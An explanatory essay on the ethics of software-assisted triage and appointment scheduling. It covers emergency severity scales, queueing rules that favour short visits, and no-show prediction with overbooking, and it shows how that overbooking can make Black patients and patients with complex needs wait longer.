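# Ethical risks of AI triage and appointment prioritisation: who waits when schedules are optimised for throughput

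## How patients are put in order and what software predicts about them

Triage means sorting patients by how soon they need care and where they should receive it. Any health service with more patients than free clinicians has to do it in some form. Nurses, doctors and receptionists have long sorted patients by judgement, sometimes with a printed scale. Hospitals, clinics and general practices now also order their queues using software that predicts, for example, how sick a patient is, whether they will turn up or which service would suit them.

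With a fixed number of staff and rooms, moving one patient forward moves another back. Managers often judge a service by its throughput, the number of patients it treats in a given time with those resources. Ordering patients to raise throughput can shorten the average wait but make some patients wait longer. Deprioritising a patient means giving them a later, shorter or less certain appointment than they would have had under another rule for ordering the queue.

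### Four points of ranking

A hypothetical woman of 60 has had pain under her right ribs, on and off, for three weeks. Her health service is also hypothetical, and combines an English general practice with an American emergency department because much of the evidence on ranking patients comes from those two settings.

A patient fills in a request form on her practice's website, and staff, software or both sort it. This is online triage, and it does not produce a diagnosis. *AI Triage in Primary Care* (Alamoudi, Kontopantelis and colleagues, 2026) describes four possible results: self-care, a routine review, an urgent assessment by a general practitioner (GP), or referral to emergency care. It lists the service's capacity among the grounds for the choice, along with symptoms and clinical risk. The same form could therefore lead to a call within the hour on a quiet day and an appointment the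 following week on a busy one.

The GP suspects gallstones and refers her to a hospital clinic. Ranking is harder to notice at this second point because she receives a date and time like everybody else. But the scheduling system may use a no-show model, a program that estimates the probability that a patient will miss an appointment. If her probability is high, the clinic may book a second patient into her slot, which is called overbooking. If both patients come, they share time meant for one, or one of them waits.

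Before the date arrives, the pain returns, much worse, and she goes to an emergency department. A triage nurse asks her questions, checks her pulse and breathing, and assigns an acuity level, the urgency category that largely determines how long she will wait.

By the fourth point she is out of immediate danger. A surgeon decides that her gallbladder should come out, but not tonight, and adds her to a surgical waiting list, where she will wait weeks or months. The hospital may call people from that list in order of arrival, by urgency category, or by a score that combines need with time waited.

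Each of these queues feeds the next. If the practice had responded to her form by advising her to visit a pharmacy, she might never have entered the clinic's queue, and the clinic's waiting-time figures would not have included her.

### The Emergency Severity Index

Emergency departments rank patients by a published rule. According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of US emergency departments use the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). Emergency physicians Richard Wuerz and David Eitel developed the idea in 1998.

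The nurse works through four questions in a fixed order. A patient who needs an immediate lifesaving intervention is level 1. One who doesn't, but is at high risk of getting worse, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress, is level 2. For everyone else, the nurse estimates how many kinds of resource the patient will use before the department can admit, discharge or transfer her. Three different blood tests count as one resource because all are laboratory work, while a blood test and a chest X-ray count as two. Tablets, crutches and repeat prescriptions don't count. Last, the nurse checks vital signs. If an adult has a pulse above 100, more than 20 breaths a minute or blood oxygen below 92%, the nurse reconsiders the patient's level and may make it more urgent.

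The woman with gallstones will probably need blood tests and an ultrasound, which puts her at level 3 unless the nurse judges her pain severe or her vital signs worrying.

ESI assigns levels 1 and 2 according to how much danger the patient is in. It ranks stable patients by how much work they are likely to make for the department, so a level 3 patient may need more tests than a level 5 patient without being sicker.

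ESI also sets no waiting time for any level, unlike the main Australian, Canadian and British scales. In Australia, an "urgent" patient counts as seen on time only if care starts within 30 minutes, according to *Waiting times overview* from AIHW, the national health statistics agency. In the United States, recommended times come from outside ESI. ODPHP, the federal office for disease prevention and health promotion, counts late visits by applying a set of these times to triage levels 1 to 5.

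| Level | How a nurse arrives at it under ESI | Recommended wait in US federal statistics |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Needs an immediate lifesaving intervention | Under 1 minute |
| 2 | High risk, newly confused, or in severe pain or distress | 1–14 minutes |
| 3 | Stable, likely to need two or more kinds of resource | 15–60 minutes |
| 4 | Stable, likely to need one kind of resource | 61–120 minutes |
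| 5 | Stable, likely to need none | Over 2 hours, up to 24 hours |

ODPHP found that 19.2% of patients waited longer than recommended in 2016 and set a target of 12.0%. Axios, in *Americans spend more than 2.5 hours in the ER* (2026), reported a share of more than 20% based on the latest federal data, so the country has not moved towards the target.

Crowding also affects the triage level a patient is given. The Emergency Nurses Association warns that triage nurses have tended to choose a level to fit the beds available, and that colleagues press them to downgrade patients when the department is full, a practice it calls "dangerous but not uncommon". It accepts that some level 2 patients will wait for a bed, but insists that they should not. It says the nurse should record the patient's actual risk, and the department should deal with the shortage of beds separately.

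A more urgent level does not guarantee seeing a clinician sooner, either. Many departments send levels 4 and 5 to a separate fast track, which handles simple cases quickly. *Does Practice Match Protocol*, a preprint, raises the concern that a less urgent patient may therefore see a clinician before a more urgent one who arrived within the same ten minutes. Level 3 patients, who now include the woman with gallstones, seem the most likely to be overtaken. *NHAMCS Validation of Emergency Severity Index* describes them, from what it calls anecdotal experience, as too complicated for the fast track and not visibly sick enough to compete for beds in the main area.

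### Three predictions and the rules that use them

Software at these four points predicts three main things.

Some software predicts severity. An emergency department model uses what staff know at arrival (vital signs, past records and sometimes the nurse's typed notes) to estimate the chance of a later event that is used as a proxy for serious illness. In the studies reviewed in *Technological Integration in Triage With AI and Machine Learning* (Ashour, Sami and colleagues, 2026), these events were usually a need for critical care, deterioration or admission to hospital.

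Another is attendance, the business of the no-show model.

Alamoudi and colleagues use "AI triage" for systems that collect information from the patient and recommend an urgency or a route, with or without a clinician checking the result. They distinguish these systems from symptom checkers, which advise the public directly and often without any clinician, and from decision support, which shows alerts or risk scores to staff. The categories overlap, since a practice can build AI triage into either of the other two.

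Somebody has to write a rule to turn these predictions into a queue, for example that patients above one score go first or that patients above another share a slot. The same no-show prediction can serve opposite rules. *AI tools built into EHRs present potential biases to vulnerable patient populations*, in Becker's Hospital Review, reported on an analysis by researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, of models that are built into electronic health records and support "targeted overbooking", in which a clinic books an extra patient alongside someone likely to be absent. MetroHealth, an American health system, used the same kind of estimate to identify patients to call. Between January and September 2022, a random selection of its adult internal medicine patients with at least a 15% predicted chance of missing an appointment received phone calls (Medical Xpress, 2023). If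 the woman with gallstones has a 40% predicted chance of not coming, she may lose half her appointment at a clinic that overbooks, or get a call and some help with attending at one that follows MetroHealth's approach.

Predictions of severity and destination can also be used in different ways. A low severity score might send a patient to the back of the main queue or straight into a fast track. An app that predicts "pharmacy" might suggest this while still letting the patient book an appointment, or it might offer no other option. Judging whether a model disadvantages a patient therefore requires knowing the rule for acting on its predictions, as well as how accurate they are.

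### Errors and how to count them

Undertriage is assigning a patient less urgency than her condition turns out to need, and overtriage is assigning more. Suppose 50 patients in a month turn out to need lifesaving treatment and nurses had placed 5 of them at level 3. Undertriage in that group is 10%. If nurses placed 200 patients at level 2 and 40 of those could safely have waited, 20% of the level 2 patients were overtriaged. Undertriage harms the patient because her illness is recognised late. Overtriage, as Ashour and colleagues point out, uses up resources and worsens crowding, so the harm falls largely on other people in the waiting room. Lowering the score at which a model raises an alarm catches more of the seriously ill, but it also moves more patients who could have waited to the front.

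Many models predict a proxy, a measurable quantity used in place of the one that matters. If two patients are equally ill, but one received $9,000 of care last year and the other, who lives far from any clinic, received $3,000, a model that uses past spending as a proxy for illness will rank the first patient higher. Triage scales applied by people use proxies too. The Emergency Nurses Association describes ESI as a proxy measure of physiologic stability and the risk of deterioration, and the scale's resource count is a proxy for urgency among stable patients.

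Research on these models often reports two measures of quality, AUC and calibration. The AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) is the chance that the model scores a random patient who has the outcome above a random patient who does not. A model with an AUC of 0.80 orders 80% of such pairs correctly. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect. Calibration is how closely predicted probabilities match what happens. If a model is well calibrated, about 40 of 200 patients with a predicted risk of 20% will have the outcome.

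A model can estimate average risk accurately but rank patients badly, or the reverse. If 23% of a clinic's patients miss their appointments, a model that gives every patient a 23% risk has the correct average but cannot distinguish between patients (AUC 0.5). Agovi, Serdarevic and colleagues (2025) found in *External Validation of an EHR-Based Model for Risk of Patient No-Show* that a widely used commercial model came close to this in Texas, with an AUC of 0.58 and an average prediction near the true rate. Another model might rank patients perfectly but predict twice each patient's true risk. This does no harm if the clinic phones the 20 patients with the highest predicted risk. But if it double-books everyone with a predicted risk above 30%, it will double-book many patients whose true risk is little more than 15%. Which error matters depends on the rule the clinic uses, and Ashour and colleagues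 warn that a high AUC does not show how a model performs at the threshold where staff would act on it.

### How widely health services use these tools

More than 142 health care organisations use the model that Agovi and colleagues tested, which belongs to Epic, a large supplier of electronic health records. ASTP/ONC, the US government's health technology office, found in a survey that 71% of American hospitals used predictive AI within their records systems in 2024, up from 66% a year earlier. Among those users, the share applying it to scheduling rose from 51% to 67%, though scheduling includes more than no-show models. Use also varied by supplier, with 90% of hospitals on the market-leading records system using predictive AI, compared with 50% of the rest.

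The visible change in England is that more patients ask for care online. Online consultation requests to general practices rose from about 2.7 million in October 2023 to 8.3 million in October 2025, according to Alamoudi and colleagues. Some of the rise reflects policy and better counting. From 1 October 2025 every practice had to keep its online system open during core hours, according to Digital Health's *Online GP consultation submissions rise to 6.5m a month* (2025), and NHS England's *Submissions via Online Consultation Systems in General Practice, October 2025* (2025) included data from two suppliers for the first time. The total reached 9.8 million in the June 2026 edition of the same series and was 9.5 million in the July 2026 edition, which had incomplete data from three suppliers.

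These figures count forms, many of which have nothing to do with AI. About a third of the October 2025 requests were not recorded as clinical, and Alamoudi and colleagues stress that not every online consultation system contains AI. Telephone calls also still outnumber online requests, with 31 million calls to practices that month, according to Pulse (2025).

In *NHS accelerates artificial intelligence rollout to cut waiting times and improve care*, NHS England announced in July 2026 that an AI triage tool in the NHS App would reach more than 200,000 people within 12 months and all of the app's users by April 2028. The tool adapts its questions to the patient's answers, then directs the patient to a GP appointment, a pharmacy, an emergency department, a community service or self-care advice, or passes the information to clinicians to help them prioritise. NHS England decided to expand it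 after a trial at one practice in Sussex. Patients will still be able to contact their practice in the traditional ways. A commercial system, Rapid Health's Smart Triage, already lets over a million patients book through the app, according to The Next Web's *NHS App will use AI to triage patients*.

Sir Jim Mackey, NHS England's chief executive, said the tool would help the people most in need of a GP appointment to get one sooner. Unless the number of appointments grows, others will get one later or not at all. That may be right, because someone with a cold may do better at a pharmacy today than at a surgery next week. A longer wait is not in itself unjust, since any order makes somebody wait. The woman with gallstones might wait longer under the software than under first come, first served, but less time than if a hurried receptionist or a nurse who misread her pain decided. Anyone who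 calls her deprioritised therefore needs to say who is seen before her and which alternative rule they are comparing the software with.

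## Throughput and the patients who need long appointments

A doctor who sees 12 patients in a three-hour session has a throughput of four patients an hour. Each patient counts once, whether the visit took 5 minutes or 50, and whether or not it helped.

Higher throughput does not always bring shorter waits, fuller use of capacity or better health, though managers often expect it to. The average wait depends on how many patients the doctor sees and in what order. Use of capacity is the share of staff or room time in use, and it can reach 100% with two long visits an hour or six short ones. Health gains depend on what happens during the visits. Emergency departments also report a "throughput time", which is the length of a patient's stay rather than a count of patients.

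### Five patients and one doctor

Suppose five patients are waiting for one doctor at nine o'clock. Four need 10 minutes each. The fifth has several long-term conditions, speaks through an interpreter and needs 40 minutes. If the doctor takes the shortest visits first, the patients wait 0, 10, 20, 30 and 40 minutes. If she takes the longest first, they wait 0, 40, 50, 60 and 70.

| | Shortest first | Longest first |
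|---|---|---|
| Mean wait | 20 minutes | 44 minutes |
| Wait of the 40-minute patient | 40 minutes | None |
| Longest wait of any patient | 40 minutes | 70 minutes |
| Patients completed by 9:40 | 4 | 1 |
| Patients completed by 10:20 | 5 | 5 |
| Doctor's time in use | 100% | 100% |

At 9:40 shortest first looks four times as productive, but by 10:20 the two orders have the same throughput. *Dynamic Scheduling with Convex Delay Costs* (Van Mieghem, 1994) states the general point that the total work outstanding is the same under any order, provided the server never idles while somebody is waiting. Shortest first lowers the mean wait because the quick patients leave early. Shortest first is hard to fault here, since even the patient with the long appointment waits less than the patient who waits longest under the other order.

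If the doctor always takes the shortest visit first and a new 10-minute patient arrives every 10 minutes, she never reaches the patient who needs a long appointment. If the short patients arrive every 11 minutes, the long patient is seen after 5 hours and 40 minutes. Computer scientists call the endless wait starvation. *PSBS* (2014), a paper on scheduling computing jobs, describes it as apparently rare in practice but still worrying. It is a more realistic concern in a clinic whose short visits nearly fill the day. Starvation is also the case in which taking the shortest visit first raises throughput permanently, because the doctor completes six patients an hour for as long as the long patient is left waiting.

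A booking system can make patients who need long appointments wait longer even if it has no rule that puts short appointments first. If it offers each caller the earliest gap that is long enough, patients who need 10 minutes fill the single 10-minute slots, and a patient who needs 40 minutes has to wait for the first day with four free slots in a row.

### Cost of waiting divided by duration

Shortest first gives every patient's minute of waiting the same weight. The cμ rule ("c-mu"), from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, lets that weight vary between patients. Here c is the harm done by one more minute's wait for a particular kind of patient, and μ is the rate at which the doctor can see such patients, which is 1 divided by the expected length of the appointment. The doctor next sees the patient with the highest c × μ, which is the harm per minute of waiting divided by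 the expected length. When c is the same for everyone, the rule becomes shortest first, as stated in a teaching note from Technion, an Israeli university.

If each 10-minute patient has a c of 1, their index is 1/10. The 40-minute patient's index is c/40, so she goes first only if her c is above 4, meaning that a minute of her waiting counts more than four times as much as a minute of anyone else's. If waiting does her three times as much harm, she still goes last. The threshold is this high because moving her ahead of one 10-minute patient shortens her wait by 10 minutes but lengthens the other patient's by 40.

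### When the rule is optimal

Van Mieghem traces the rule to Smith, who suggested it for a fixed set of jobs all present at the start, like the five patients at nine o'clock. Cox and Smith proved it in 1961 for jobs that arrive at random. *Complexity-Augmented Triage* (Saghafian, Hopp and colleagues, 2014) lists the conditions of that proof: jobs arrive independently and at random, a single server finishes each job before starting another and never idles, the aim is to minimise an average cost, and every customer is classified correctly.

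In *The cμ rule revisited*, Buyukkoc, Varaiya and Walrand (1985) removed every restriction on arrivals but made two other assumptions. The server must be able to interrupt one customer's service to serve another, and a customer's chance of finishing in the next moment must not depend on how long the service has already lasted. They showed that if a schedule served a customer with a lower index before one with a higher index, swapping the two would reduce the total waiting cost, so that schedule could not be the best.

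These proofs also assume that each extra minute of waiting does a patient the same harm, which is often untrue of illness. Van Mieghem's generalised rule allows for harm that grows faster the longer someone waits. The doctor divides the harm of each patient's next minute of waiting, given the wait so far, by the expected length of the appointment, and sees the patient with the highest result first. Van Mieghem proved that this comes close to minimising total harm when a system runs near full capacity. Suppose harm grows with the square of the time waited, and a patient who needs 10 minutes arrives every 10 minutes, as before. These patients each wait about 30 minutes, and the patient who needs a long appointment overtakes them once she has waited more than four times as long, so the doctor sees her soon after the two-hour mark instead of never. For a similar reason, some surgical waiting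 lists use scores that rise with time waited.

Scheduling software also has to predict who will need a long visit. *Design and Scheduling of an AI-based Queueing System* (2024) adapts the rule to this case by adjusting the cost of each predicted class for the model's known errors, and proves that this version is also optimal near full capacity. If 20 of every 100 patients whom a model labels "short" turn out to need 40 minutes, the average for that label is 16 minutes, so a scheduler should plan on 16. This gives the right total for the queue, but those 20 patients still each get a slot less than half as long as they need.

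Inaccurate estimates of appointment length do not protect patients who need long appointments either. *Scheduling With Inexact Job Sizes* (2019) compared methods for scheduling computing jobs of uncertain length and found that running the job with the shortest estimate first came close to the best average result in many realistic cases. A manager who cares only about the average therefore has good reason to book the shortest estimated appointments first, even with a mediocre model.

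### The argument for throughput

The argument for throughput is that capacity is fixed, at least in the short term, and waiting harms everyone who waits, so completing more visits means less harm. A service should therefore prioritise the patients whose visits it can complete soonest. Saghafian and colleagues quote a version of this argument from 1917 recommendations for treating mass casualties, which state that "The greatest good of the greatest number must be the rule." Even an urgent case might have to wait if it would take a long time, because the surgeon could treat a dozen others meanwhile.

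Saghafian and colleagues' own proposal is milder. A triage nurse judges urgency as usual, then guesses whether the patient will need more than one interaction (a procedure, investigation or consultation). Urgent patients still go before non-urgent ones, but within each group simple cases go before complex ones. The researchers simulated an emergency department with 22 beds and four physicians, using a year of arrivals at the University of Michigan's hospital. They assumed that nurses misjudge urgency in 10% of patients and complexity in 17%. The rate of adverse events was 9.4% lower than with ranking by urgency alone, and the average stay was 36 minutes (7.6%) shorter.

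This is the best evidence here for putting short cases first, because it measures harm as well as the number of visits. But it is a simulation, and its gains are averages over all patients. Non-urgent complex patients go to the back of the queue, behind patients who used to have the same priority.

Even if the number of doctors is fixed for the week, the time each patient takes depends partly on the service's own choices. *Professional Interpreter Services and the Impact on Hospital Care Outcomes*, a review, reports an outpatient study by Fagan and colleagues in which clinicians spent 36.3 minutes on visits with a telephone interpreter and 26.8 on visits with an interpreter in the room. In an emergency department that Grover and colleagues studied, patients stayed 141 minutes with a telephone interpreter and 116 with one present. Neither comparison includes patients who needed no interpreter.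 But if a hospital relies on telephone interpreters and then ranks patients by expected duration, it may be making some patients wait longer because of how it chose to interpret for them.

The extra time may not be spent with the doctor. *Disparities in eye clinic patient encounters among patients requiring language interpreter services* found that needing an interpreter affected time with the technician, who takes the history and often tests the patient's sight, more than time with the clinician. For patients who spoke languages other than Spanish, the extra technician time was no longer statistically significant after adjustment for age, repeat visits and new-patient status. A scheduler that assumes all these patients need longer with the doctor would make them wait for time they may not use.

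Services can also raise throughput without putting long visits last. Shryock (2026) reported that a triage protocol cut the average emergency stay by 11 minutes, with no added resources and no loss of safety, in a 13-week field trial with more than 11,000 patients at Mayo Clinic Arizona. Healthcare Innovation's *Study* reports that the protocol identifies patients who can safely be treated in a chair, which leaves beds for those who need to lie down. Patients with complex problems could benefit from that.

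Choosing the quick cases can use up some of the time it is meant to save. *Discretionary Task Ordering* (Ibanez, Clark and Staats, 2018), a study of 2.4 million radiological diagnoses, found that doctors who departed from their assigned order tended to pick the tasks they expected to finish fastest. Departing from the order lowered productivity, especially when doctors picked the shortest tasks. Part of the loss comes from the time doctors spend choosing, which software could spare them, so the finding is stronger evidence against letting busy staff choose than against an automated queue.

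Waiting harms every patient, but not equally, and the cμ rule allows for the difference through c, the weight it gives to the harm of waiting. A clinic that ranks by duration alone has set c to the same value for every patient, usually without anyone deciding to. *Patient prioritization tools and their effectiveness in non-emergency healthcare services* (Déry, Ruiz and colleagues, 2019) cites findings that patients with chronic conditions fail to get timely care because staff consider them less urgent than others. Such a patient can be given lower priority both for a low c and for a long visit.

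A patient with several problems may have a stronger claim to an early appointment than her appointment length suggests. *Patient-level and practice-level factors associated with consultation duration* (Stevens, Bankhead and colleagues, 2017) mentions an earlier estimate that each additional problem adds about 2 minutes to a GP consultation. On that estimate, if a patient with one problem needs 10 minutes, a patient with three needs 14. If delay does the same harm for every problem, the second patient's index (harm from delay divided by appointment length) is 3/14, more than double the first patient's 1/10, so she should go first. However, the 2 minutes may reflect how much time GPs had left rather than how much each problem required.

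Waiting-time figures leave out patients who never join the queue. *‘I Am Not The Doctor For You’* (Lagu, Haywood and colleagues, 2022) reports on three focus groups with 22 American physicians about patients with disabilities. One said it was hard to meet these patients' needs in 15 minutes, and a specialist called them "a disruption to clinic flow". A primary care doctor who hired a sign-language interpreter lost $30 on every visit. Some participants described turning disabled patients away or discharging them, and one specialist did this by saying that the practice took no new patients. A sample of 22 volunteers cannot show how common this is, but their accounts show how a clinic could improve both its throughput and its average wait by not treating the patients who need the most time.

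The premise that more completed visits mean less harm is the weakest, because a completed visit may not have dealt with the patient's problem. A patient quoted in *Patients' views on interactions with practitioners for type 2 diabetes* described running out of time after 10 minutes and having to "make another appointment and so it goes on". If a doctor splits a 20-minute problem into two 10-minute visits, throughput doubles but the patient is no better off. She has to travel and wait twice, and staff have to handle an extra booking.

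In England, people with intellectual disabilities see their GP more often than other patients, but not for longer at a time. *Comparing the number and length of primary care consultations* (Tyrer, Morriss and colleagues, 2022) examined records from 2017 to 2019 for 7,794 people with intellectual disabilities and 176,807 other patients. Those with intellectual disabilities had 1.9 times as many GP consultations, and so nearly twice as much GP time in total, but their consultations averaged 9.3 minutes against 9.4 for the others. Only 18.2% of their consultations lasted 15 minutes or more, the length the British Medical Association recommends for complex conditions, against 20.9% for everyone else. Among patients with cerebral palsy, the figures were 13.8% and 19.2%.

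Patients with several conditions get slightly longer visits. In *Primary care consultation length by deprivation and multimorbidity in England*, Gopfert, Deeny and colleagues (2020) analysed about 1.26 million consultations, which lasted 10.9 minutes on average, and found that patients with six or more conditions got 0.9 extra minutes. Patients in the most deprived fifth of areas got about half a minute less than those in the least deprived, however many conditions they had. So someone with both physical and mental illness in a deprived area had, on average, as long with the GP as someone with at most one condition in a well-off area.

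Stevens and colleagues also found only small differences between groups, and suggest this may mean that practices treat patients equitably. That interpretation holds only if the groups need similar amounts of time, which is hard to believe of a person with six conditions and a person with none. The pressure to see many patients seems a better explanation. In their data, practices that provided one more GP consultation per patient per year had consultations about 33 seconds shorter. They also cite a study of two practices in which patients who had longer first consultations came back less often over the next four weeks. If that holds widely, shortening appointments to meet demand also creates some of it, because patients return more often.

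All three analyses of English records measured how long a GP had the record open, and none measured how long patients had waited for the appointment. They therefore show that patients who need long appointments are deprioritised by getting appointments too short for their needs, but not that they wait longer to be seen.

### Long slots, maximum waits and minutes of need

A clinic can reserve some long slots for patients who need them. *Challenges of managing people with multimorbidity in today's healthcare systems* cites evidence that longer consultations for complex patients in deprived areas can reduce GPs' stress and help patients manage their conditions. Simulations by Saghafian and colleagues support a similar approach on grounds of efficiency. They found it was better to send simple and complex patients to separate streams, each with staff and rooms to match its workload, and rank by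 urgency within each stream, than to separate patients by urgency and rank them by complexity. Separate streams also prevent patients from being seen ahead of complex patients just because their visits are shorter.

The number of reserved slots then determines how long these patients wait. If five patients a week need 40 minutes and the clinic reserves four slots, the waiting list for long appointments grows by one each week while everyone else gets in promptly. If only three need them, one slot goes unused unless staff release it in time to book four short visits. Even twice the usual length may not be enough. Doctors in *Physicians’ experiences of assessing and supporting fatigued patients in primary care* had 20 or 30 minutes per visit and still reported issuing sick leave they might have avoided, because there was no time for a proper discussion.

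A maximum wait is a simpler guarantee. Suppose the five-patient clinic promises that nobody will wait more than 60 minutes, and 10-minute patients keep arriving every 10 minutes. The doctor sees the long patient from 10:00 to 10:40. Every short patient who arrives after that waits 70 minutes instead of 30, which breaks the promise, until arrivals slow down or a second doctor joins. At full capacity, the guarantee unavoidably adds the long patient's 40 minutes to other patients' waits. Many would still think that fairer than one patient waiting forever.

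How software handles the limit also matters. *Improving Upon the generalized c-mu rule* (2025) examines jobs for which the penalty for delay is small until a deadline and large after it. Van Mieghem's rule accounts only for the penalty of the next minute's delay, so it puts these jobs first only once they have missed the deadline. In simulations with normal traffic, moving them up beforehand substantially reduced the total penalty. A hospital that wants nobody to wait more than an hour has to start raising a patient's priority well before the hour is up.

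The remaining reply is to change what the service counts, from visits completed to minutes of need met. The doctor in the example has then met 40 minutes of need by 9:40 under either order. The service can weight waiting in the same way, by multiplying each patient's wait by the minutes that patient needs. The total is then 2,200 whether the shortest or longest visits go first, so seeing the long patient first no longer worsens the figures and the doctor can rank by urgency instead. This amounts to setting the long patient's c at exactly 4, the break-even point, which removes the penalty for needing a long visit without giving her any advantage.

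Need is hard to measure. Counting minutes spent would reward slow doctors, so somebody has to estimate beforehand how long each patient needs, and past visits are a poor guide. A model trained on the records that Tyrer and colleagues used would estimate that people with intellectual disabilities need about 9 minutes, because that is what GPs gave them. It would also reproduce local habits, since the share of consultations lasting 15 minutes or more ranged from 2% to 46% between practices. Asking at booking would avoid both problems, but one specialist in Lagu and colleagues' focus groups doubted that the office ever knew in advance that a disabled patient was coming. Staff can make usable estimates when asked. Saghafian and colleagues assumed a 17% error rate for judging complexity, which they took from Vance and Sprivulis's study of triage nurses who judged it when patients arrived.

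## Predicted non-attendance and overbooking

The proofs about the best order for a queue assume that the doctor never sits idle while somebody is waiting. A missed appointment breaks that assumption, because the people who could have used the slot are at home waiting for a later appointment. *Predictive model-based interventions to reduce outpatient no-shows* (Oikonomidi, Norman and colleagues) cites a worldwide average no-show rate of 23%, and almost 5.7 million missed outpatient appointments in the UK's National Health Service in 2019–20.

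A clinic can overbook at random or at fixed times of day to fill gaps left by missed appointments. A model that predicts no-shows lets the clinic choose which patients share a slot. Overbooking based on these predictions worked better than either of the other methods in the simulation studies reviewed in *Adaptive Double-Booking Strategy for Outpatient Scheduling Using Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

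### How the likeliest absentees end up together

The model first scores each patient's risk from such things as age, distance from the hospital, how far ahead the patient booked and how many appointments they have missed before. A scheduling program then searches for the timetable with the lowest expected cost:

cost = (weight × patients' waiting time) + (weight × doctor's overtime) + (weight × doctor's idle time)

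The clinic chooses how much weight to give idle time, overtime and waiting. It will double-book more slots if it cares most about idle time than if it cares most about overtime or waiting.

Suppose the woman with gallstones has a 40% predicted risk of not coming, and the clinic books another patient with a 40% risk into her 30-minute slot. Both come 36% of the time (0.6 × 0.6), one comes 48% of the time and neither comes 16% of the time. If she attends, there is a 60% chance that the other patient does too, and then an even chance that the doctor sees the other patient first. So she has a 30% chance of waiting through the other patient's visit. That chance would be the same even if she was always going to come, because it depends only on the other patient.

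To see why a program would pair these two, suppose there are three patients and two slots, at 9:00 and 9:30, and the 9:30 slot has to take two people. Patient A has a 10% risk of not coming, and patients B and C have a 40% risk each.

| | A alone, B and C share | C alone, A and B share |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that both patients in the shared slot attend | 36% | 54% |
| Expected waiting, all patients together | 10.8 minutes | 16.2 minutes |
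| Expected overtime | 10.8 minutes | 16.2 minutes |
| Expected idle time | 7.8 minutes | 13.2 minutes |
| Average wait of A, when A attends | None | 9 minutes |
| Average wait of B, when B attends | 9 minutes | 13.5 minutes |

Putting B and C together means less waiting, overtime and idle time, so it is the better schedule however the clinic weights the three. A, the reliable patient, gets a slot to herself, where she is unlikely to leave the doctor idle. When a shared slot comes earlier in the day, any overrun also delays the next patient. The program may therefore put another likely absentee in the next slot, because the doctor can catch up if that patient doesn't come.

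The longer waits caused by overbooking fall on patients who were predicted to miss their appointments but came. Overbooking therefore can't penalise patients for being unreliable, although it is sometimes defended on those grounds, because those who stay away don't wait.

### Longer waits for Black patients

If one group of patients has higher predicted risks of missing appointments than another, that group will get more of the shared slots. In *Overbooked and Overlooked* (2021), Samorani, Harris and colleagues measured this effect using data from a large specialty clinic where Black patients were more likely than other patients to miss appointments. About 60% of the clinic's patients were white and 30% were Black (Healthcare Brew, *Black patients wait longer to see their doc*, 2023). The data covered about 40,000 appointments (Healthcare IT News, *Scheduling systems lead to longer wait times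 for Black patients*).

In simulated schedules for the clinic's patients, Black patients waited about 30% longer than the others under the standard objective. If other patients waited 10 minutes on average, Black patients would wait 13. The extra three minutes is a small harm for one visit, but it recurs at every visit and falls on people who already have worse access to care.

Samorani and colleagues then tried several ways to close the gap, some by changing the predictions and some by changing what the program minimises.

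| Change to the standard method | Extra wait of Black patients | Loss of efficiency |
|---|---|---|
| None | About 30% | None |
| Give every patient the same predicted risk | None | 14% |
| Leave socio-economic inputs out of the model | 10% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the individuals expected to wait longest | 8% | 4% |
| Minimise the wait of the racial group expected to wait longest | Not statistically significant | 1% |

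The last row shows a "race-aware" objective. The predictions don't change, so Black patients still have higher predicted risks, but the program now minimises the waiting time of whichever racial group would otherwise wait longest, rather than everybody's waiting time. The methods that ignored race either left a gap between groups or had much higher costs. The race-aware version probably adds so little cost because the groups overlap. Many non-Black patients also have high predicted risks, and the program can move some of them into shared slots in place of Black patients with similar risks.

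Harris called this "a rare win-win-win situation" in *New Research Shows How to Overcome Racial Bias in Healthcare Systems* (2021), a release from INFORMS, the journal's publisher. That seems too generous, because if the total cost barely changes and Black patients wait less, then other patients wait longer, or the doctor spends more time idle or working late. The stronger argument is that the old distribution had no good justification. Samorani and colleagues argue that Black patients often miss appointments because of obstacles that past discrimination created, and that a worse slot penalises them again for those obstacles.

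One objection to the race-aware rule is that it may give two patients with the same predicted risk different slots because of their race. Another is that it equalises averages between groups but does little for individuals. A white patient who lost her car and missed three visits may still have to share a slot, and the rule makes this more likely. In Virginia Commonwealth University's *Overbooked and Overlooked*, an interview about the research, Harris suggests that clinics check for gaps by any demographic or socio-economic factor and balance the schedule accordingly. This would help the patient without a car only if the clinic records whether patients have cars.

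### The case against overbooking at UCSF

The University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) came to doubt that clinics should use predictions to overbook at all. According to *Root of Some Health Disparities May be Buried in Technology* (Mace, 2021), UCSF's health system was losing about 250,000 appointment slots a year and considered using the no-show model in its Epic records system to decide whom to overbook. Sara Murray, a physician and informatics executive at UCSF, and two colleagues found that the model's inputs included ethnicity, religion, financial class and body mass index.

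UCSF's data scientists built their own version without these sensitive inputs. It used the time and day of the appointment, how far ahead the patient had booked, and the patient's earlier no-shows. Murray said it performed about the same as Epic's, so the sensitive inputs had added almost nothing to what the patient's attendance record already showed.

Murray and her colleagues thought the attendance record had the same problem. People who lose pay when they leave work, or who depend on an unreliable bus, miss more appointments. A model without data on their income, race or address still rates them as high risk, because their past absences indirectly reflect that information. This also explains why Samorani and colleagues still found a 10% gap after removing the socio-economic inputs.

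*Behavioral and Engagement Predictors of Arthroplasty Clinic No-Shows* (Alananzeh, Khabaz and colleagues, 2026) found that past attendance was the strongest predictor of missed appointments among 17,614 patients at hip and knee replacement clinics in Los Angeles. For each increase of 10 percentage points in the share of earlier appointments a patient had missed, the odds of missing the next one were about 26% higher. After adjusting for past attendance, patients on Medicaid, the US insurance programme for people on low incomes, still had 36% higher odds of a no-show, and patients out of work through disability had 51% higher odds. Disparities also appear in England, where *Attendance at remote versus in-person outpatient appointments in an NHS Trust* reports higher rates of missed appointments among Black, Mixed and "Other" ethnic groups than among white patients.

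Some absences come from barriers that a clinic can lower. In *Closing the gap*, a study of American telehealth, the odds of missing a remote appointment were 63% lower than the odds of missing one in person. Travel is only part of the explanation, because patients who choose remote visits may differ from those who don't, and Black and Hispanic patients still missed more remote appointments than white patients. The University of Pennsylvania's *Automated calls added to SMS reminders reduce missed appointments* describes a survey of 186 patients who had missed a visit. The most common reason, given by 22%, was that they hadn't known they had an appointment.

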